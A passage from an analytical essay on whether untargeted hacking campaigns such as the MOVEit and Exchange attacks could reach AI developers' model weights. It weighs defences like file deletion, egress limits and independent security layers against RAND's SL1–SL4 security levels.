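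There is better evidence for deleting old files. Nova Scotia's privacy commissioner found in her investigation, *MOVEit File Transfer System Privacy Breach* (Ralph, 2025), that staff had often used MOVEit to store files when they should have used it only to send them. The government had set no limit on how long files could stay there. Ralph concluded that this greatly worsened the breach and that much of the stolen information would otherwise not have been there. She gives no figure for the difference, but it could be very large. If files arrive at a steady rate, a server that keeps them for a week holds less than 1% as many as one that keeps them for three years.

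Deletion also works against a zero-day that nobody has discovered, because it doesn't depend on keeping the attacker out. Deletion is harder on a mail server, where people expect to find old messages. It can also take a long time to arrange. Almost three years after the theft, the Government of Nova Scotia's *Nova Scotia Post Incident Response Final Status Report* (2026) described its response to the commissioner's recommendations as complete or ongoing.

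Isolation means separating a server from the rest of the network so that an intruder can't easily go further. It appears to have worked in Nova Scotia, where IBM investigators confirmed that the theft was confined to MOVEit. But Cl0p usually had no need to go further, so cases like this don't show whether isolation would have stopped it.

Exchange was a harder test, because many organisations' mail servers held passwords that could give access to the rest of the network. Microsoft thought organisations could avoid many of the most damaging later steps by giving each account only the permissions it needed and restricting movement between machines. Black Kingdom's clumsy attempts to spread only weakly support this, because a more skilful group would have been a better test.

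One way to limit outgoing data is to restrict which outside machines a server may contact. Progress recommended this for MOVEit in June 2024 after the discovery of another serious flaw, according to Rapid7 (2024). It might not have stopped the 2023 theft. CISA's description shows that LEMURLOOT sent data back in its replies to the attackers' own web requests, so the server didn't have to open a connection itself.

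The other form restricts how much data can leave. This suits model weights much better than a file transfer server, which exists to send large files to outsiders. One of RAND's examples for SL3 is a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour on certain connections to the weights. At that rate, copying one terabyte would take about 285 years. At SL4, hardware has to enforce a limit on all connections together, for example 5% of the size of the weights per year. RAND's experts disagreed about whether developers could do this without severely disrupting legitimate work. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a scheme that is similarly meant to make secret copying take days or years instead of minutes or hours. Neither campaign tested such limits on weights.

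Hunting for web shells worked better in the Exchange attacks than in the MOVEit campaign, mainly because defenders had more time. LEMURLOOT, the MOVEit web shell, was hard to notice because it returned a "not found" message to anyone without the password. David and colleagues suggest looking for recently created page files in the server's main folder, since files there rarely change. RAND's SL3 includes a similar check, frequently comparing software that matters to the security of the weights with a known good copy. But Cl0p could take what it wanted within hours or days, so in most cases a search would only have revealed the theft after it had happened.

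Many Exchange intruders left a web shell and came back later, which gave owners a chance to remove it first. But a search for web shells could still miss an intruder. Microsoft saw Lemon Duck run commands on some servers without installing a web shell, and other attackers created administrator accounts or turned on remote access. These changes use ordinary Windows features, so a scan for malicious files may not find them.

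Nova Scotia made a related mistake by assuming that a patched server was safe. It restored its service on 1 June without having found the theft. It took the server offline again the next day, after Canada's cyber security centre advised it to investigate suspicious internet addresses.

The defences with the best evidence reduce what an intruder can find or reach. They directly affect whether a break-in leads to the weights, though they do not prevent the break-in itself.

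### Two developers

One imaginary developer, A, guards its weights to SL4 but runs a file transfer server with a flaw that only a criminal group knows about. Another, B, is at SL2 and has no such server.

| Attack | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| The group exploits every copy of the file transfer product it can reach | Attackers break in and copy the files on the server | Attackers have nothing to exploit |
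| A criminal syndicate sets out to steal the weights | The theft probably fails | The theft has a much better chance |

The untargeted campaign breaches Developer A, even though it has the stronger security. Developer A hasn't been careless, since RAND's levels don't forbid file transfer servers and no patch exists. Developer B escapes because it happens not to run the exploited software, which wouldn't protect it from a syndicate willing to look for another way in.

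But developer A loses only what is on the server, perhaps contracts and staff records. It would lose its weights in the same attack only if someone had left a copy there or the server held credentials that gave access to them. A developer that allowed either would not be at SL4. Even SL2 rules out keeping weights as ordinary files that anyone can copy.

Developer B was lucky, but the group may still get the developer's staff records if its payroll company runs the same file transfer product.

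The exposure formula can also estimate the yearly chance of losing the weights. For small probabilities, this is roughly the sum of h × d over all products, where d is the chance that a break-in through that product leads to the weights. The invented figures used earlier put d at one in 400 for a server at the edge of the network and one in ten for a machine that holds the weights. With h at 2%, 20 edge servers give a chance of about 0.1% a year. A single exposed machine-learning server adds 0.2%, twice as much as all 20 edge servers.

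The tier makes the most difference for machine-learning platforms. RAND expects that popular ones would fail the strict software review required at SL4 because they depend on so much outside code. A developer that met SL4 would have to replace such a platform or put great effort into securing it. Either step would reduce the risk from untargeted campaigns, which are most likely to reach the weights through this kind of product.

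### Whether a breach leads to the weights

RAND's levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 should be able to keep a campaign like MOVEit away from its weights, whether MOVEit was an OC2 or an OC3 operation. This is a strong objection to the claim that the weights are exposed whatever tier the developer prepares for. It does not weaken the claim about break-ins, because RAND never suggests that a developer at SL3 will keep every server safe.

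SL3 also requires two independent layers of security. RAND counts layers as independent only if the security team believes each would hold even if attackers had completely defeated the other. Testers examine each layer separately and treat the failure of one as a failure of the whole system.

Suppose an intruder has a 10% chance of getting through any one layer. Two independent layers reduce that chance to 1%, and the four required at SL4 reduce it to 0.01%. A mass exploitation campaign usually depends on flaws in a single product. Attackers used all four Exchange flaws to take over the same server, so even those flaws together would normally defeat one layer at most.

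Layers are often less independent than they look. If the company's central directory controls the logins for both layers, an attacker who takes over the directory gets through both at once, and his chance of success is back to 10%. This is a realistic worry because of the passwords left on Exchange servers.

Such a company would have only one layer in RAND's sense, whatever its plans called for. The best reply to both objections is therefore that developers may not have reached the level they are preparing for. As a small example, OpenAI was still rolling out new controls when the TanStack attack happened. RAND also warns that one neglected route, such as a less secure copy of the weights stored elsewhere, can defeat otherwise comprehensive security.

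There is good reason to doubt that all developers have reached SL3. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that some had committed to protecting their weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) expected self-regulation to leave security standards uneven across the industry. Even published commitments can be hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised Anthropic's policy for giving only a vague estimate of the resources it would devote to containment instead of a measurable threshold.

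This reply is important in practice, but it changes the claim. The original argument was that preparation doesn't help, while this reply assumes that it would have helped if the developer had finished it. If an untargeted campaign reached the weights of a developer that promised SL3 and delivered SL2, the attack wouldn't show that SL3 gives no protection, because the developer never reached SL3.

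The record so far fits the view that break-ins are common and thefts of weights are rare. *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although attackers had breached leading AI companies in other ways, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that the defences work, because a developer might not notice a theft or might keep it quiet, and criminals may not have tried very hard. Even without a confirmed theft, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked.

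For weights, then, the argument fails because a breach somewhere at a developer does not always reach the asset that the tier protects. It can reach the weights if an exposed server holds them or leads straight to them, which is probably more common at SL1 and SL2, where RAND does not require independent layers of defense. But a developer that has reached SL3 should be able to lose a file transfer server without losing its model.

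### What lies outside the protected core

The argument is much stronger for assets other than weights. RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are valuable and partly because they are easier to protect, since they are very large and few people need to read them directly. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that a thief who obtains them can also remove the model's safeguards and distribute the result. RAND's benchmarks include measures for the wider network, but RAND treats the confidentiality of source code, training data and model designs as outside its scope.

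Measures that protect weights well may do little for these other assets. At the limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, a thief would need centuries to copy a terabyte but only six minutes to copy a 40-kilobyte file of research code. RAND notes that a model's design is small enough to send over a network or for an engineer to remember, and that many more people need to know it. A developer could therefore reach SL4 for its weights and still lose a year's research when a criminal looking for payroll data steals the contents of its mailboxes.

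Stolen credentials are a harder case because they can give an intruder access to the weights. An administrator's password may get him through the inner layers of defence, though one that opens only a code repository would not. RAND's SL3 limits the damage by requiring several people to approve changes to sensitive code and by keeping even authorised staff from reading the weights directly. An intruder with one employee's password would still face those controls, but with several employees' passwords he might be able to approve his own changes. SL4 therefore adds a delay of at least 24 hours in which someone else could notice them.

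Vendors are the other large gap, although RAND's security levels include rules for them. At SL2, a developer reviews its vendors' security. At SL3, any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must have security comparable to the developer's own, and no outside service may have access to the weights. If a developer enforced these SL3 rules, a breach at a vendor should not expose the developer's weights and should rarely expose its other important secrets.

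A developer has limited control over its vendors. A payroll company with hundreds of clients is unlikely to rebuild its systems to satisfy one of them, and the developer may not consider staff records sensitive enough to insist. Vendors also have their own vendors, whose software the developer never sees. Even a supplier that handles nothing secret can hold useful details. Information from the Mercor breach, for example, helped strangers work out where to find an Anthropic model. A rule based on who can reach sensitive material works only if the developer recognises in advance which material is sensitive.
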